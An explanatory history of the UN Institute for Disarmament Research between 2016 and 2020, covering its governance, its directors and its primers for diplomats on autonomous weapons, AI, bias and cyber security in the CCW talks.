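# UNIDIR's turn to emerging technology, 2016 to 2020, and the directorship of Renata Dwan

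## What is UNIDIR, and who led it between 2016 and 2020?

The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) is a small institute in Geneva that studies disarmament, arms control and international security for the UN's member states. It is part of the UN but chooses its own research, and it relies mostly on voluntary funding from governments and foundations. It studies subjects ranging from nuclear weapons to ammunition storage in Somalia, and has studied autonomous weapons since 2013. UNIDIR had two directors between 2016 and 2020. Jarmo Sareva, a Finnish diplomat, led it until 2018, followed by Renata Dwan, an Irish specialist in peace operations.

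### Founding, statute and trustees

The United Nations traces the idea for UNIDIR to France, at the General Assembly's 1978 special session on disarmament. The Assembly recalls in *Activities and operations of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2024) that it asked the Secretary-General on 11 December 1979 to create the institute. UNIDIR opened in October 1980. It began as an interim arrangement inside the United Nations Institute for Training and Research, according to a United Nations (1984) report on its draft statute. In 1982 the Assembly decided that the institute should be autonomous and have a statute.

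The statute took two more years because of problems over funding. A first draft reached the Assembly in 1983. The committee that vets UN spending objected that the draft tried to provide both for an institute funded by donations and for one funded partly by the UN's regular budget, and warned that this vagueness could cause difficulties later. The Assembly sent the text back and approved a revised version on 17 December 1984, by 141 votes to 1 with 3 abstentions, in the resolution *United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (1984). Voluntary contributions became the main source of income, and the UN's own support could not exceed half that amount.

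Under its statute, the institute has four tasks: to supply states with data on security and the arms race, to help all states take an informed part in disarmament, to assist ongoing negotiations with objective studies, and to do longer-term research that might prompt new negotiations. Much of its later work on autonomous weapons falls under the second task, especially its primers, which are short papers that explain a technical subject to non-specialist diplomats.

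UNIDIR is not a negotiating body. Only states can accept or refuse a text in forums such as the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, and UNIDIR has no vote there. But its researchers do support the negotiations directly. According to the director's yearly report to the General Assembly (United Nations, 2018), the Conference set up five working groups in 2018 and asked UNIDIR for briefings and background papers for all of them. The 2021 edition of the report (United Nations, 2021) describes a closer role in two parallel sets of talks on cyber security, where the institute advised both chairs, summarised what delegations had submitted and "produced multiple iterations of the draft negotiation texts". Drafting for the chairs gives UNIDIR some influence over what states discuss, even though states can reject any of the wording.

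UNIDIR answers to a Board of Trustees whose members also form the UN Secretary-General's Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters. The Secretary-General picks them, and they advise him on disarmament policy. They meet twice a year, alternating between New York and Geneva. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament department, the trustees review the institute's projects, personnel, finances and plans. They also approve its programme of work and budget. Some are scholars and some are serving officials. In 2021 the members included the head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department, a member of the British House of Lords and an assistant professor from Tilburg.

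The Board's two jobs can overlap. In 2019, while advising the Secretary-General on nuclear risk, it commended a framework that UNIDIR had just produced. The same year, its members, acting as trustees, approved the UNIDIR director's report. The United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2019) records both actions. The Board praises UNIDIR in most years, but that praise should be discounted somewhat because it comes from the institute's own governing body.

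The Secretary-General appoints the director, who reports to the General Assembly every year. The Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and security, formally considers the institute only once every five years, as UNIDIR (2020) explained in a background note before the review due that autumn.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

UNIDIR aimed most of its work on autonomy at diplomats working under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons, such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, through separate protocols. An autonomous weapon system is, roughly, a weapon that can select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated it, though states dispute the exact definition. The treaty's members held an informal meeting of experts on the subject each year from 2014 to 2016. At the end of 2016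 they replaced these meetings with a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in November 2017.

Every state that has joined the treaty may send a delegation to the GGE on autonomous weapons. These delegations are usually made up of diplomats with some military, legal or technical advisers, so the group is not the panel of specialists its name suggests. Other states, international organisations and campaign groups may attend as observers. The group decides by consensus, so a single determined delegation can block a text. In 2017 a different UN group of experts, on cyber security, failed to agree under the same rule, and UNIDIR devoted its annual cyber conference that October to what to do next. UNIDIR has no say in the decisions of the GGE on autonomous weapons, but it briefed the group in 2017 as an outside expert.

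### Sareva, Dwan and Geiss

The United Nations (2014) announced Sareva's appointment on 21 October 2014. He led UNIDIR from 2015 to 2018, according to *Jarmo Sareva*, a MyData conference biography. He was a career diplomat who had held UN posts since 2006. When he left Geneva, he became Finland's first Ambassador for Innovation.

Secretary-General António Guterres announced Dwan's appointment on 19 January 2018, and she took office that March. She left for Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, whose *Renata Dwan Joins as Deputy Director and Senior Executive Officer* gives 16 November 2020 as her first day there. Some lists of directors extend her term into 2021, apparently because they count up to the naming of her successor, Robin Geiss, a German professor of international law. The United Nations' *Robin Geiss* (2021) dates Guterres's announcement of that appointment to 5 February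 2021. Geiss started on 1 April, according to *Personalien* (2021), the personnel column of Vereinte Nationen, a German journal on the UN. UNIDIR's *Our people* still lists him as director.

It is unclear who ran UNIDIR between directors. The United Nations named no acting head when it announced Dwan or Geiss. For the handover in early 2018, the obvious guess is the deputy director. UNIDIR had one at the end of 2017, and a later vacancy notice for the post, UNIDIR's *Deputy Director* (2021), makes the deputy officer-in-charge whenever the director is absent. That guess doesn't work for the longer gap, from mid-November 2020 to the end of March 2021, because UNIDIR was planning to "re-establish" the post in 2021 and so presumably had no deputy when Dwan left.

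All of UNIDIR's work in 2016 and 2017, including its work for the first meeting of the GGE on autonomous weapons, took place under Sareva, before Dwan arrived. The yearly reports make this easy to miss, because a director often presents a predecessor's work. The United Nations (2017) report on 2016 came out while Sareva was still in office. But Dwan's first report, published in July 2018, covers January 2017 to May 2018, and fourteen of those seventeen months precede her arrival. In the accompanying note, the trustees welcome her and endorse her strategic vision, then praise the range of projects completed in 2017, in which she had no part. The report on 2020 appeared in July 2021, when Geiss was director, although Dwan had led the institute for most of 2020.

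### Why Dwan?

Dwan's background was in conflicts and how they are managed. She earned a doctorate in international relations at Oxford, then was deputy director of the European security programme at the EastWest Institute in Budapest from 1997 to 1999. For the next six years she headed the programme on armed conflict and conflict management at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). She also advised the European Union on its first crisis management operation.

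Dwan joined the UN in 2005 and worked on peace operations for twelve years. She led teams at headquarters covering Asia and Mali, and served as special assistant and chief of staff in the UN Supervision Mission in Syria. She also led UN-wide policy reviews of peacekeeping and of security sector reform (rebuilding a country's army and police), and headed the Secretary-General's initiative on peace operations. Immediately before joining UNIDIR, she was Chief of Policy and Best Practices for the two departments that ran and supplied peacekeeping missions.

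Dwan's earlier career included no work on weapons technology and little on arms control, though she had worked at SIPRI, a leading centre for arms research. When the University of Oxford announced her appointment to its alumni, it called her an expert in peacekeeping and security. But she knew how to run a research programme, and she had long experience of getting UN departments to change how they worked.

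The UN gave no reasons for choosing Dwan, but the timing suggests that reform was a factor. After a financial crisis in 2015, the General Assembly had asked for an independent assessment of UNIDIR's funding and operating model. The assessors did their work in the first quarter of 2018, just as Dwan arrived. The new director would have to spend much of the first year on the institute's structure and on persuading member states to fund it. Dwan was a reformer who had run research teams, which may be why she was chosen.

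When the UN introduced Geiss, the next director, in 2021, the first sentence about his career mentioned his focus on the impact of new technologies on peace and security. The corresponding sentence about Dwan in 2018 mentioned peace and security and her peacekeeping post. Such announcements describe the person who got the job and may reveal little about what the selectors were looking for. Still, Dwan would have been an unusual choice if the UN had wanted a technologist.

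### The institute she took over

At the end of 2017, UNIDIR had five institutional staff: the director, the deputy director, the chief of research, a budget and finance officer, and a team assistant. Together they planned the research, raised money, reported to donors, represented the institute and handled its logistics. The three most senior also did their own research.

UNIDIR hired everyone else project by project, because donors had tied 82 per cent of its money in 2017 to specific research projects. These researchers, some in Geneva and some elsewhere, worked on the UN's contracts for consultants. Consultants could not supervise staff or do any administrative task that required access to Umoja, the UN's management software, so the five had to handle the paperwork for every project. The institute had also lacked dedicated communications staff since the late 1990s. The people whom the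 independent assessors interviewed thought its low visibility outside Geneva was a serious obstacle to its influence.

UNIDIR still ran 38 projects, held 45 events and issued 40 publications in the seventeen months to May 2018. Its work fell into four programmes, on weapons of mass destruction, conventional weapons, "emerging security issues", and security and society. Technology sat mainly in the programme on emerging security issues, which covered AI and autonomous weapons, cyber security and outer space. Kerstin Vignard led this work as deputy director, according to *What's in a Name?*, a profile by the Maxwell School, the American university school where she had studied. Armed drones came under security and society.

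AI was a small part of UNIDIR's research. Dwan's first report describes that research under 25 headings, of which one covers AI and autonomous weapons, four cyber security, two outer space, seven weapons of mass destruction and ten conventional arms. Headings are a crude measure, since one can cover several papers and meetings, as the AI heading does, but they give a fair idea of the proportions. In early 2018 UNIDIR worked mainly on nuclear and conventional arms, with an established sideline in technology. Its work on autonomy was already about five years old.

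In October 2020, Dwan wrote in her introduction to UNIDIR (2020), a booklet for the institute's fortieth anniversary, that the institute had doubled its team and tripled its publications. The doubling is hard to test because the figure of five for 2017 excludes researchers, while the totals of 28 full-time personnel before 2020 and 32 by the end of that year include them. The claim of tripling looks overstated when measured from the institute she inherited, which issued forty publications in seventeen months, or about 28 a year. UNIDIR issued 42 in 2019 and 52 in 2020, so output had not quite doubled.

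## What did UNIDIR tell diplomats about autonomous weapons and AI?

UNIDIR mainly advised diplomats on how to discuss autonomous weapons. It distinguished the different fears that states had about them, explained technical terms that delegates were using loosely, and described what machine learning could do. It took no side on whether to ban the weapons. Most of this advice came from one project, "The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies", which started in 2013 and had produced nine short papers by the end of 2018. Most of the papers share the project's title, so they are easiest to tell apart by number.

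### Who ran the project, and who paid for it

The project began under Theresa Hitchens, Sareva's predecessor, in the same year that Christof Heyns, a UN human rights expert, called for a moratorium on "lethal autonomous robots". The project's first paper, *Framing Discussions on the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), was meant to provide concepts for thinking about autonomy rather than specific policy recommendations.

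Kerstin Vignard, the deputy director, appears to have led the project. She was the contact for one of its early events, *Considering the Drivers for the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2015). She also drafted the paper on cyber operations and moderated two of the project's events in autumn 2017.

Germany's foreign ministry sponsored the third phase of the project, which included the papers on definitions and bias. Germany also had a stake in the talks, where it was proposing a non-binding declaration with France. There is little sign that its money affected the paper on definitions, in which UNIDIR criticised the French definition at some length.

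| Item | Begun | Published or held | Project donors named |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 6, definitions | Under Sareva | 2017, under Sareva | Germany |
| No. 7, cyber operations | 2015, under Sareva | 2017, under Sareva | Canada, Germany, Ireland, Netherlands, Switzerland |
| "Tech-gaming" exercise | Under Sareva | November 2017, under Sareva | Germany |
| No. 8, artificial intelligence | Probably under Sareva | Between February and early April 2018, around Dwan's arrival | None |
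| No. 9, algorithmic bias | October 2017, under Sareva | August 2018 or later, under Dwan | Germany |

Dwan therefore inherited nearly all of this work. The bias primer is the only item that clearly came out during her term, and it grew out of an event held five months before she took office.

### Definitions and fears

When states set up the GGE on autonomous weapons, they asked it to consider a working definition. UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (No. 6, 2017) warned that this would be hard because each state's preferred definition depended on what it was worried about. It sorted these worries under ten headings, including human dignity, compliance with the laws of war, arms races, accidents and access to civilian technology, and then compared six existing definitions.

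Whether the Phalanx, one of UNIDIR's examples of an existing system, counts as an autonomous weapon depends on the definition. It is a gun that ships have carried for over thirty years to shoot down incoming missiles. Once the crew switches it on, it can fire without further human action. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets without human intervention, which seems to cover the Phalanx. France's definition required a total absence of human supervision and no link to the chain of command, which excludes it. The British definition required a system that understands a commander's intent, which no weapon of the time could do.

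Governments that fear losing human control over killing have reason to prefer a broad definition like the ICRC's, but those that fear new rules on their own arsenals have reason to prefer a narrow one, because the talks will then concern weapons that nobody has built. UNIDIR observed that some states seemed reluctant to discuss a wide definition for this reason. The narrow Dutch definition covered only weapons that nobody could stop after launch, and the Dutch government itself saw no reason why a state would want a weapon outside human control. Switzerland's definition was so broad that it might include almost every modern weapon.

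UNIDIR grouped the definitions by what they describe: the machine, the human's role, or the tasks the human hands over. It was most sceptical of definitions based on the machine, because technology changes quickly and a technical description soon goes out of date. The same hardware can also serve different purposes. An army might fit a driverless supply convoy with a gun to defend its load. The convoy would then have the sensors and weapon of an autonomous weapon system, but a definition might miss it because its designers built it to carry supplies.

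Definitions based on tasks have problems too. The American definition depends on whether the human or the machine selects the target. UNIDIR pointed out that a commander could name a whole class of objects, such as "vehicles", as the target. The weapon would then count as only semi-autonomous, because the commander had formally selected the target, even though the weapon chose which vehicles to hit.

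UNIDIR suggested using all three approaches in order. States would first agree what role humans should keep, then identify the tasks where autonomy threatens that role, and only then discuss technology. UNIDIR also advised states to define autonomous weapons broadly and decide afterwards which ones to regulate. This is sensible, since a state can accept that the Phalanx is autonomous without agreeing to give it up. But UNIDIR's advice isn't neutral. Starting with the human role suits states that want a rule about human control, and a broad definition brings existing weapons into the discussion, which some governments wanted to avoid.

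### Cyber operations and the $23 million textbook

UN talks on cyber security and on autonomous weapons involved different diplomats, often from different sections of the same foreign ministry. Vignard argued in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, No. 7 in the series (2017), that each group was missing something, because autonomous weapons run on software that an enemy can attack. She didn't want to merge the talks, since cyber operations raise separate legal questions, such as what counts as territory or an armed attack.

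Vignard described three ways in which autonomous weapons and cyber operations are connected. Autonomous weapons give their owners' opponents a reason to develop better cyber attacks, which in turn push the owners to strengthen their defences. Autonomous systems can interact in ways that nobody planned. An attacker can also take over a weapon or feed it false data.

Vignard's example of an unplanned interaction comes from online bookselling. Two sellers used automatic pricing for the same biology textbook, which normally cost less than $40. The programs reacted to each other until the price passed $23 million, and it stayed inflated until a person noticed. Neither program had malfunctioned. She worried that opposing military systems could escalate in the same way before anyone had time to intervene, and that an attacker might trigger this deliberately.

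The comparison has limits, since armed forces can add checks that the booksellers did not use. Vignard's point about surprise is harder to answer. People value machine learning partly because it finds solutions they would not have thought of, as when DeepMind's AlphaGo made a move in a 2016 Go match that experts called "non-human". But operators who are used to surprising behaviour from a weapon lose one of the signs that someone has hacked it.

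### Inside the first meeting

The GGE on autonomous weapons nearly failed to meet in 2017. The treaty's members pay for its meetings, and its president cancelled the session planned for that spring and summer because of unpaid dues, most of them Brazil's. Brazil paid later in the year, and 86 countries took part from 13 to 17 November, according to Wareham (2018), in *Report on Activities*. Mary Wareham coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a ban, so she was not a neutral judge of the outcome, but she kept a detailed record of who spoke.

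UNIDIR made a statement in the general debate and provided a speaker for an expert panel on the last morning. By then the chair, the Indian ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill, had given states a draft of the group's report. Only states may submit working papers, so UNIDIR's primers had no official standing.

UNIDIR had a more formal role in some other UN expert groups than in the GGE on autonomous weapons. In her first report to the General Assembly, Dwan listed "expert briefings" to the GGE, but described UNIDIR as "technical consultant" to the groups on cyber security and on a treaty to ban the production of nuclear weapons material. The cyber group had at most 25 member states and admitted no observers, as Vignard noted, so a consultant had access that other outsiders lacked. The meetings on autonomous weapons were open, and UNIDIR was one of many contributors.

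Side events gave UNIDIR more time with delegates. One, in New York on 5 October 2017, was about bias in machine learning. UNIDIR's programme for the event, *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2017), lists Gill as a respondent to the speakers. He chaired the group's first session a month later.

Another was a "tech-gaming" exercise, in which states considered how small technical advances might change their view of whether a weapon was legal, acceptable or useful. This was almost certainly the event that UNIDIR held during the Geneva session on 14 November. UNIDIR's invitation, *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2017), describes two sessions built around imaginary weapons, one in the morning set in the near future and one in the afternoon set five and fifteen years ahead. Vignard moderated with Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think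 tank.

The exercise addressed a problem that UNIDIR had raised in No. 6. Weapons were becoming autonomous gradually, for example by staying in the air or operating without communications for longer, and no single improvement was an obvious point at which to object. Delegates could work through a series of small changes and find out where their objections began.

At the end of the week the group agreed on three topics for 2018: the characteristics of the weapons, the interaction between humans and machines, and possible policy responses. Wareham counted 22 states that now supported a ban. Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States strongly opposed even a political agreement.

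### The AI primer and its critic

UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (No. 8, 2018) introduces AI to delegates with no technical training. Its central distinction is between intelligence, the ability to work out the best way to reach a goal, and autonomy, the freedom to act on it. A chess grandmaster whose hands are tied is intelligent but has little autonomy. Machines therefore don't become autonomous just by becoming more intelligent, because people have to decide to give them more freedom.

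The most useful example for arms control is the computing power used by DeepMind's AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself. It used 5,000 specialised chips to generate practice games and 64 more to train its network, but needed only four to play once trained. Only a few organisations may therefore be able to build an advanced system, while many more can use a copy.

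Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, criticized the primer in *Unpriming the pump* on 8 April 2018, the day before the group's second session. Suchman (2018) objected that the primer named no authors and that its special thanks to Scharre suggested a strong influence from CNAS. She also argued that it presented AI as progressing rapidly, when delegates most needed to know the technology's limits.

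She was right about the authorship. In its online catalogue, UNIDIR credits *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2018) to its Security and Technology Programme, which didn't exist until January 2019. No. 6 has no named author either, so this was not unusual for the series, but the lack of a named author makes Scharre's role hard to judge. He probably had a good deal of influence, since he had run the scenario exercise with Vignard a few months earlier and the primer's reading list includes his book *Army of None*. That doesn't mean CNAS had influence as an institution, and the primer does not argue for American policy. It ends with a call for a discussion that includes ethicists and civil society.

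Suchman's criticism of the content is partly unfair. She called the primer's definition of AI a tautology because it describes the field as devoted to making machines intelligent, but the primer's next sentence defines intelligence. She also objected to a passage implying that more intelligent systems could handle more autonomy successfully, but her quotation stops just before UNIDIR adds that humans choose how much autonomy to grant. The primer does cover the limits of the AI of its time, explaining that a network trained on a new task tended to forget the old one, and that war is full of surprises that make systems hard to test.

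Her main complaint still holds, because most of these warnings come late in the paper. No. 8 opens with AlphaGo Zero's victories in a game with fixed rules and a clear goal, and battles have neither. It spends about a page on superintelligence, quoting Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates, but its list of practical uses for AI includes no military ones. It also says that machines can now reliably beat humans at recognising images. Overall, No. 8 gives a rosier picture of AI than No. 7, which UNIDIR had published only months earlier. In No. 7, Vignard explained how someone could slightly alter a stop sign so that a driverless car mistakes it for a different sign. She also warned that success in games "should not give us false confidence" about war.

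The next primer included some of what Suchman wanted. It discussed failure in more detail and named outside contributors. UNIDIR hadn't conceived it as a reply to her, since the event that led to it took place six months before she wrote.

### Five kinds of bias

UNIDIR's paper No. 9, *Algorithmic Bias and the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2018), uses "bias" to mean any departure from a standard, whether good or bad. Meeting one standard can require an algorithm to fail another. A bank's program might predict loan defaults more accurately if it used applicants' race, but many countries forbid this, so the bank must accept a less accurate program to comply with the law.

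UNIDIR identified five sources of bias:

- **Training data:** the examples used to train the system don't match the conditions where it will operate.
- **Focus:** the system uses information that it shouldn't.
- **Processing:** the algorithm itself skews the result, sometimes because its designers want to correct another bias.
- **Transfer:** someone uses the system in a setting it wasn't built for, such as a city instead of open country.
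- **Interpretation:** the user misunderstands what the system's output means.

UNIDIR illustrated the last of these with a weapon that fires on any ship crossing a boundary. Its commander wrongly believes it distinguishes friendly ships from hostile ones. The weapon fires on a friendly ship that crosses the boundary but does not fire on an enemy ship waiting just outside. It worked as its designers intended, so testing the software would not have revealed the problem.

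The example matters for arms control because states usually review a weapon and its intended use. UNIDIR argued that they would also need to know where the training data came from and how well commanders understood the system. It didn't think anyone could remove all bias, and it warned that correcting one kind can introduce another.

### Can UNIDIR's ideas be found in the guiding principles?

The group met twice in 2018 and agreed on ten possible guiding principles that August. It added an eleventh, on human-machine interaction, in 2019, and the treaty's members endorsed the full list that November. Under the principles, international humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, and humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. States should assess risks, guard against hacking and avoid hampering peaceful technology. The principles are not legally binding, and they don't define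 an autonomous weapon, which UNIDIR had tried to help the group do in No. 6.

*UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) matched the institute's findings to the topics that the group had discussed. The large overlap doesn't show that UNIDIR influenced the group, because the institute chose many of its subjects to suit the group's agenda. Some of the principles also clearly came from the talks themselves. According to Digital Watch's *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems concludes first meeting*, states had already agreed in November 2017 that humanitarian law applied and that their work should not hamper civilian research.

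The principle on security, which mentions hacking and "data spoofing" (feeding a system false data), is the one UNIDIR is most likely to have influenced. UNIDIR held a public event and an expert meeting on cyber threats to autonomous weapons in late 2015. The treaty's members mentioned the risk when they created the group in 2016, Gill raised it in a discussion paper in September 2017, and Vignard's primer followed. This order of events is consistent with UNIDIR's influence, but other people were making the same point. Scharre had written about hacking and spoofing in a 2016 report for CNAS, which Vignard quoted.

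Bias is another possibility. The principles don't mention it, but Spazian and colleagues note that the group's 2019 report refers to biases in training data. UNIDIR had arranged for the chair to discuss the subject two years earlier, though it was also in the news by then.

In one principle, states agreed not to describe these technologies in human terms when making policy, although UNIDIR itself had written in No. 8 that AI systems "often think in ways that are strange". None of the principles contains a phrase that clearly comes from the primers. UNIDIR probably helped to put hacking, and perhaps bias, on the agenda, but states wrote the principles.

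The talks continued after 2019. In 2023 the treaty's members asked the group to draw up elements of a possible agreement, without deciding whether it would be legally binding. They asked the group to report back at the Review Conference scheduled for November 2026.

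## What did the Security and Technology Programme of 2019 change?

The Security and Technology Programme mostly brought existing research together. UNIDIR had worked on cyber security since the late 1990s and on autonomous weapons since 2013. The programme's main additions were a yearly conference on technologies that states were not yet discussing formally, and research on military uses of AI other than weapons. It opened in January 2019, ten months after Dwan took office, as one of four programmes.

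### What did the Secretary-General ask for?

Guterres launched the Agenda for Disarmament in Geneva on 24 May 2018. In *The UN Secretary-General's launch of a new disarmament agenda*, Bauer identifies three priorities: eliminating weapons of mass destruction, reducing the harm from conventional weapons, and addressing new military technologies. Of the plan's 40 actions, UNIDIR was to take forward 10 and help with 16 more.

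In *An Agenda for Disarmament* (United Nations, 2018), Guterres asked UNIDIR to support states with "impartial and accessible studies" of new weapons. He also asked it to bring governments together with researchers, civil society and companies to discuss new technologies. UNIDIR cites actions 27 and 28 as its mandate for these discussions. It was also to work with UNODA to explore common standards for armed drones and to help states share information about the legal reviews they must carry out for new weapons.

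Guterres kept the most political task for himself, promising to support states in drawing up measures, legally binding or not, to keep humans in control of the use of force. UNIDIR could therefore continue to avoid taking a position on a ban. He also asked for accessible studies, which UNIDIR was already producing, having written primers on autonomy for four years.

Guterres also called for "broader consideration" of AI in military systems other than autonomous weapons, but he did not assign this to anyone. UNIDIR took it up over the next two years.

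### From projects to programmes

The trustees met at the end of June 2018, five weeks after the launch, and endorsed a three-year research agenda with four programmes covering conventional arms, weapons of mass destruction, security and technology, and gender. Dwan wrote in her second yearly report to the General Assembly (United Nations, 2019) that this structure reflected a recommendation by Guterres. His recommendation came out in July, after the endorsement, but the trustees had already considered the independent assessment on which he based it.

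The four older headings in United Nations (2018) seem to have been used mainly to list separate projects. Under the new model, each programme had a multi-year plan, and UNIDIR organised its staff around the programmes. The aim was to build expertise and work on a subject for longer than one project.

UNIDIR also moved some subjects to new headings:

| Work | Heading in early 2018 | Programme from 2019 |
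|---|---|---|
| Cyber security | Emerging security issues | Security and technology |
| Autonomous weapons and AI | Emerging security issues | Security and technology |
| Armed drones | Security and society | Security and technology |
| Outer space | Emerging security issues | Weapons of mass destruction and other strategic weapons |
| Innovations Dialogue | Did not exist | Security and technology |

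The new programme was therefore roughly the old "emerging security issues" with drones added and outer space removed.

The programme had three objectives: to help states develop and apply shared norms for the responsible and safe use of technology, to improve their understanding of how digital technology can cause instability, and to explore how arms control could use new technology as well as respond to its risks. None of them mentions AI. The first continued UNIDIR's work on cyber norms. The third was partly about using technology as a tool for disarmament, which the primers on autonomous weapons had not covered.

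Dwan mentions "Programme Leads" in her report but does not name them. The best evidence of who did the work comes from the programme's first big conference, in August 2019. Kerstin Vignard, who had led the earlier technology research, moderated the opening session. Giacomo Persi Paoli of UNIDIR helped lead a session on blockchain and moderated a panel on uses of technology in disarmament. Merel Ekelhof, also of UNIDIR, appeared with the speakers on connected devices.

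### Drones and the Cyber Policy Portal

Dwan's 2019 report lists seven publications under security and technology. Four are about armed drones, two are about cyber security, and one is the primer on algorithmic bias. The list starts in June 2018, seven months before the programme existed, so some earlier work appears under the new name.

Guterres had worried that armed drones could spread quickly because they are cheap, and that their small size and precision made it tempting to use them in secret. He also worried that governments might be readier to use force because drones pose little risk to their operators. UNIDIR studied how armed drones were spreading and what might happen if states used them against each other in a crisis. It also ran a tabletop exercise in which policymakers worked through an imaginary scenario.

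UNIDIR concluded that this work reinforced Guterres's call for more openness about the transfer and use of drones. But in 2019 the trustees noted a "current lack of interest among Member States" in exploring new regulations, according to the United Nations account of their meetings. They suggested working through existing export controls and the Arms Trade Treaty instead.

The Cyber Policy Portal is a website with short profiles of the cyber policies of every UN member state and of regional and international organisations. It is meant to make governments less likely to misread each other by letting them look up each other's policies. UNIDIR launched it in January 2019, the same month as the programme, so most of the preparation must have happened earlier. By 15 April the portal had attracted 4,700 users from 143 states and nearly 22,000 page views.

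These figures average fewer than five pages per user, which shows curiosity more than influence. Better evidence of influence came in 2020, when several states endorsed the portal during UN talks on cyber security, although the source for this is the institute's own report for that year (United Nations). By then users from 206 states and territories had visited the portal.

UNIDIR also continued its annual cyber conference, which began in 2012. The September 2018 conference was the largest up to then. In January 2019 UNIDIR hosted public hearings of the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, an outside group developing norms for states and companies. More than 130 people attended.

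### The first Innovations Dialogue

In December 2018 the General Assembly asked UNIDIR to hold a one-day informal seminar on science, technology and international security. UNIDIR decided to make it a yearly event, the Innovations Dialogue, and held the first one in Geneva on 19 August 2019. Germany, India, Qatar and Switzerland sponsored it.

The organisers chose subjects that fell outside existing UN talks. UNIDIR's *The 2019 Innovations Dialogue* (2019) argues that those talks had narrow mandates, concentrated on current or near-term technology, and did not always involve the companies and engineers developing it. The day covered quantum computing, blockchain (a hard-to-alter record shared by many parties), the internet of things (everyday objects and equipment connected to a network), and AI.

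AI had a 40-minute discussion, while the other three technologies each had an introductory session of an hour and three-quarters. UNIDIR may have thought that diplomats needed less of an introduction to AI because the GGE on autonomous weapons had been meeting for nearly two years. The discussion covered AI "beyond weapon systems", including its use in cyber conflict, strategic command and military decision-making.

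The speakers were Kobi Leins of the University of Melbourne and Arun Sukumar of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank. The main recommendation was to stop treating AI as a single technology. An AI system combines data, algorithms, sensors and sometimes machinery that acts on the results, and people make choices about each. Policymakers who discuss "AI" in general can miss where a particular system is likely to fail.

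Most of the advice was about data. Speakers wanted governments to understand what their data could be used for before rushing to adopt AI or making rules about selling information. A transport department, for example, might sell records of traffic and vehicle registrations without asking the interior or foreign ministry about security. The data and the buyer might have no obvious connection with weapons, so an arms control official might never hear about the sale.

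A later panel discussed computer chips that build AI into a sensor. Such a chip can observe, decide and act with little or no human involvement, which is highly contentious in a weapon. But armed forces can also use smart sensors to monitor the temperature and humidity of ammunition stores, where poor conditions can make explosives unsafe. UNIDIR had long helped governments manage their ammunition, so this was a practical example of how technology could help with its older work.

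States declare transfers of certain chemicals under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and two governments sometimes give contradictory accounts of the same transfer. A shared blockchain record could expose or prevent such discrepancies, but UNIDIR acknowledged that it couldn't guarantee that the original entry was true.

Participants warned against believing that any one invention "changes everything". UNIDIR thought people should see digital technology as a marathon instead of a race, because the major breakthroughs would take decades. That forecast has proved much too slow for AI. UNIDIR also doubted that traditional arms control would work well on technologies that private companies develop and others can easily copy, and suggested looking at technical standards, incentives for companies, and even taxes.

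Project Ploughshares' *3 Key Takeaways from the Innovations Dialogue*, written by a participant, lists the need for clearer definitions first. UNIDIR had given diplomats similar advice about autonomous weapons two years earlier.

### The AI studies of 2019 and 2020

Lydia Kostopoulos, who moderated the AI discussion, also wrote UNIDIR's 2019 primer *The Role of Data in Algorithmic Decision-Making*. She argued that diplomats had paid too little attention to data. A machine-learning system needs data both for training and for making decisions once in use. Her primer follows data from creation through collection and organisation to use, and considers how an adversary might corrupt it.

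In 2020 UNIDIR published three larger studies, on swarms, on the "black box" problem and on arms control.

Most states agreed that humans should keep control over the use of force, but not on what control meant. UNIDIR's infographic *The Human Element in Decisions About the Use of Force* (2020) shows that people make important decisions at three levels: strategic, operational and tactical. A decision at one level affects the others, so human control can involve much more than a last chance to call off an attack.

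*Swarm Robotics* (2020) applies this question to groups of robots that coordinate with each other. UNIDIR recommended that states study how armed forces would command such swarms, to learn how human control might work or fail in practice. Nobody could steer each robot in a large swarm, so a commander would have to control the group as a whole, perhaps by setting its task and the area where it may operate.

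Swarms make it harder to write a rule on human control. Requiring a person to approve every movement or strike would remove much of a large swarm's military value, while requiring a person only to set the mission would let the machines make many of the decisions that worry supporters of a ban. UNIDIR's approach gives delegates a specific system to discuss, though it does not resolve their disagreement over how much control to require.

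In the Agenda for Disarmament, Guterres had warned that autonomous weapons might do things that were "unanticipated or unexplainable". UNIDIR's *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020) treats these as two separate problems. A system is predictable if it does what people expect, and understandable if people can make sense of why it does what it does.

A system can be predictable without being understandable, or the reverse. An image-recognition program might identify tanks correctly in thousands of tests although its engineers cannot explain how. They can predict its results under test conditions, but may not know what change in the weather or landscape would make it fail. A weapon with simple, fully published rules can also surprise its users in a situation its designers never considered.

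The distinction affects how states should check weapons. They can rely mainly on testing if predictability is enough, but good test results may not make a system acceptable if commanders must also understand it. UNIDIR asked how much of each quality a weapon needs in a given use, and how to guarantee it. The answer probably depends on the setting, since an error over open sea is usually less dangerous to civilians than one in a city.

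*Modernizing Arms Control* (2020) is about AI that helps armed forces make decisions. UNIDIR placed this AI in a "digital grey zone" between AI-enabled weapons and ordinary uses of civilian AI, such as transport and logistics. Talks about autonomous weapons can easily overlook a program that advises a commander because it does not fire anything, but bad advice can still lead to an attack.

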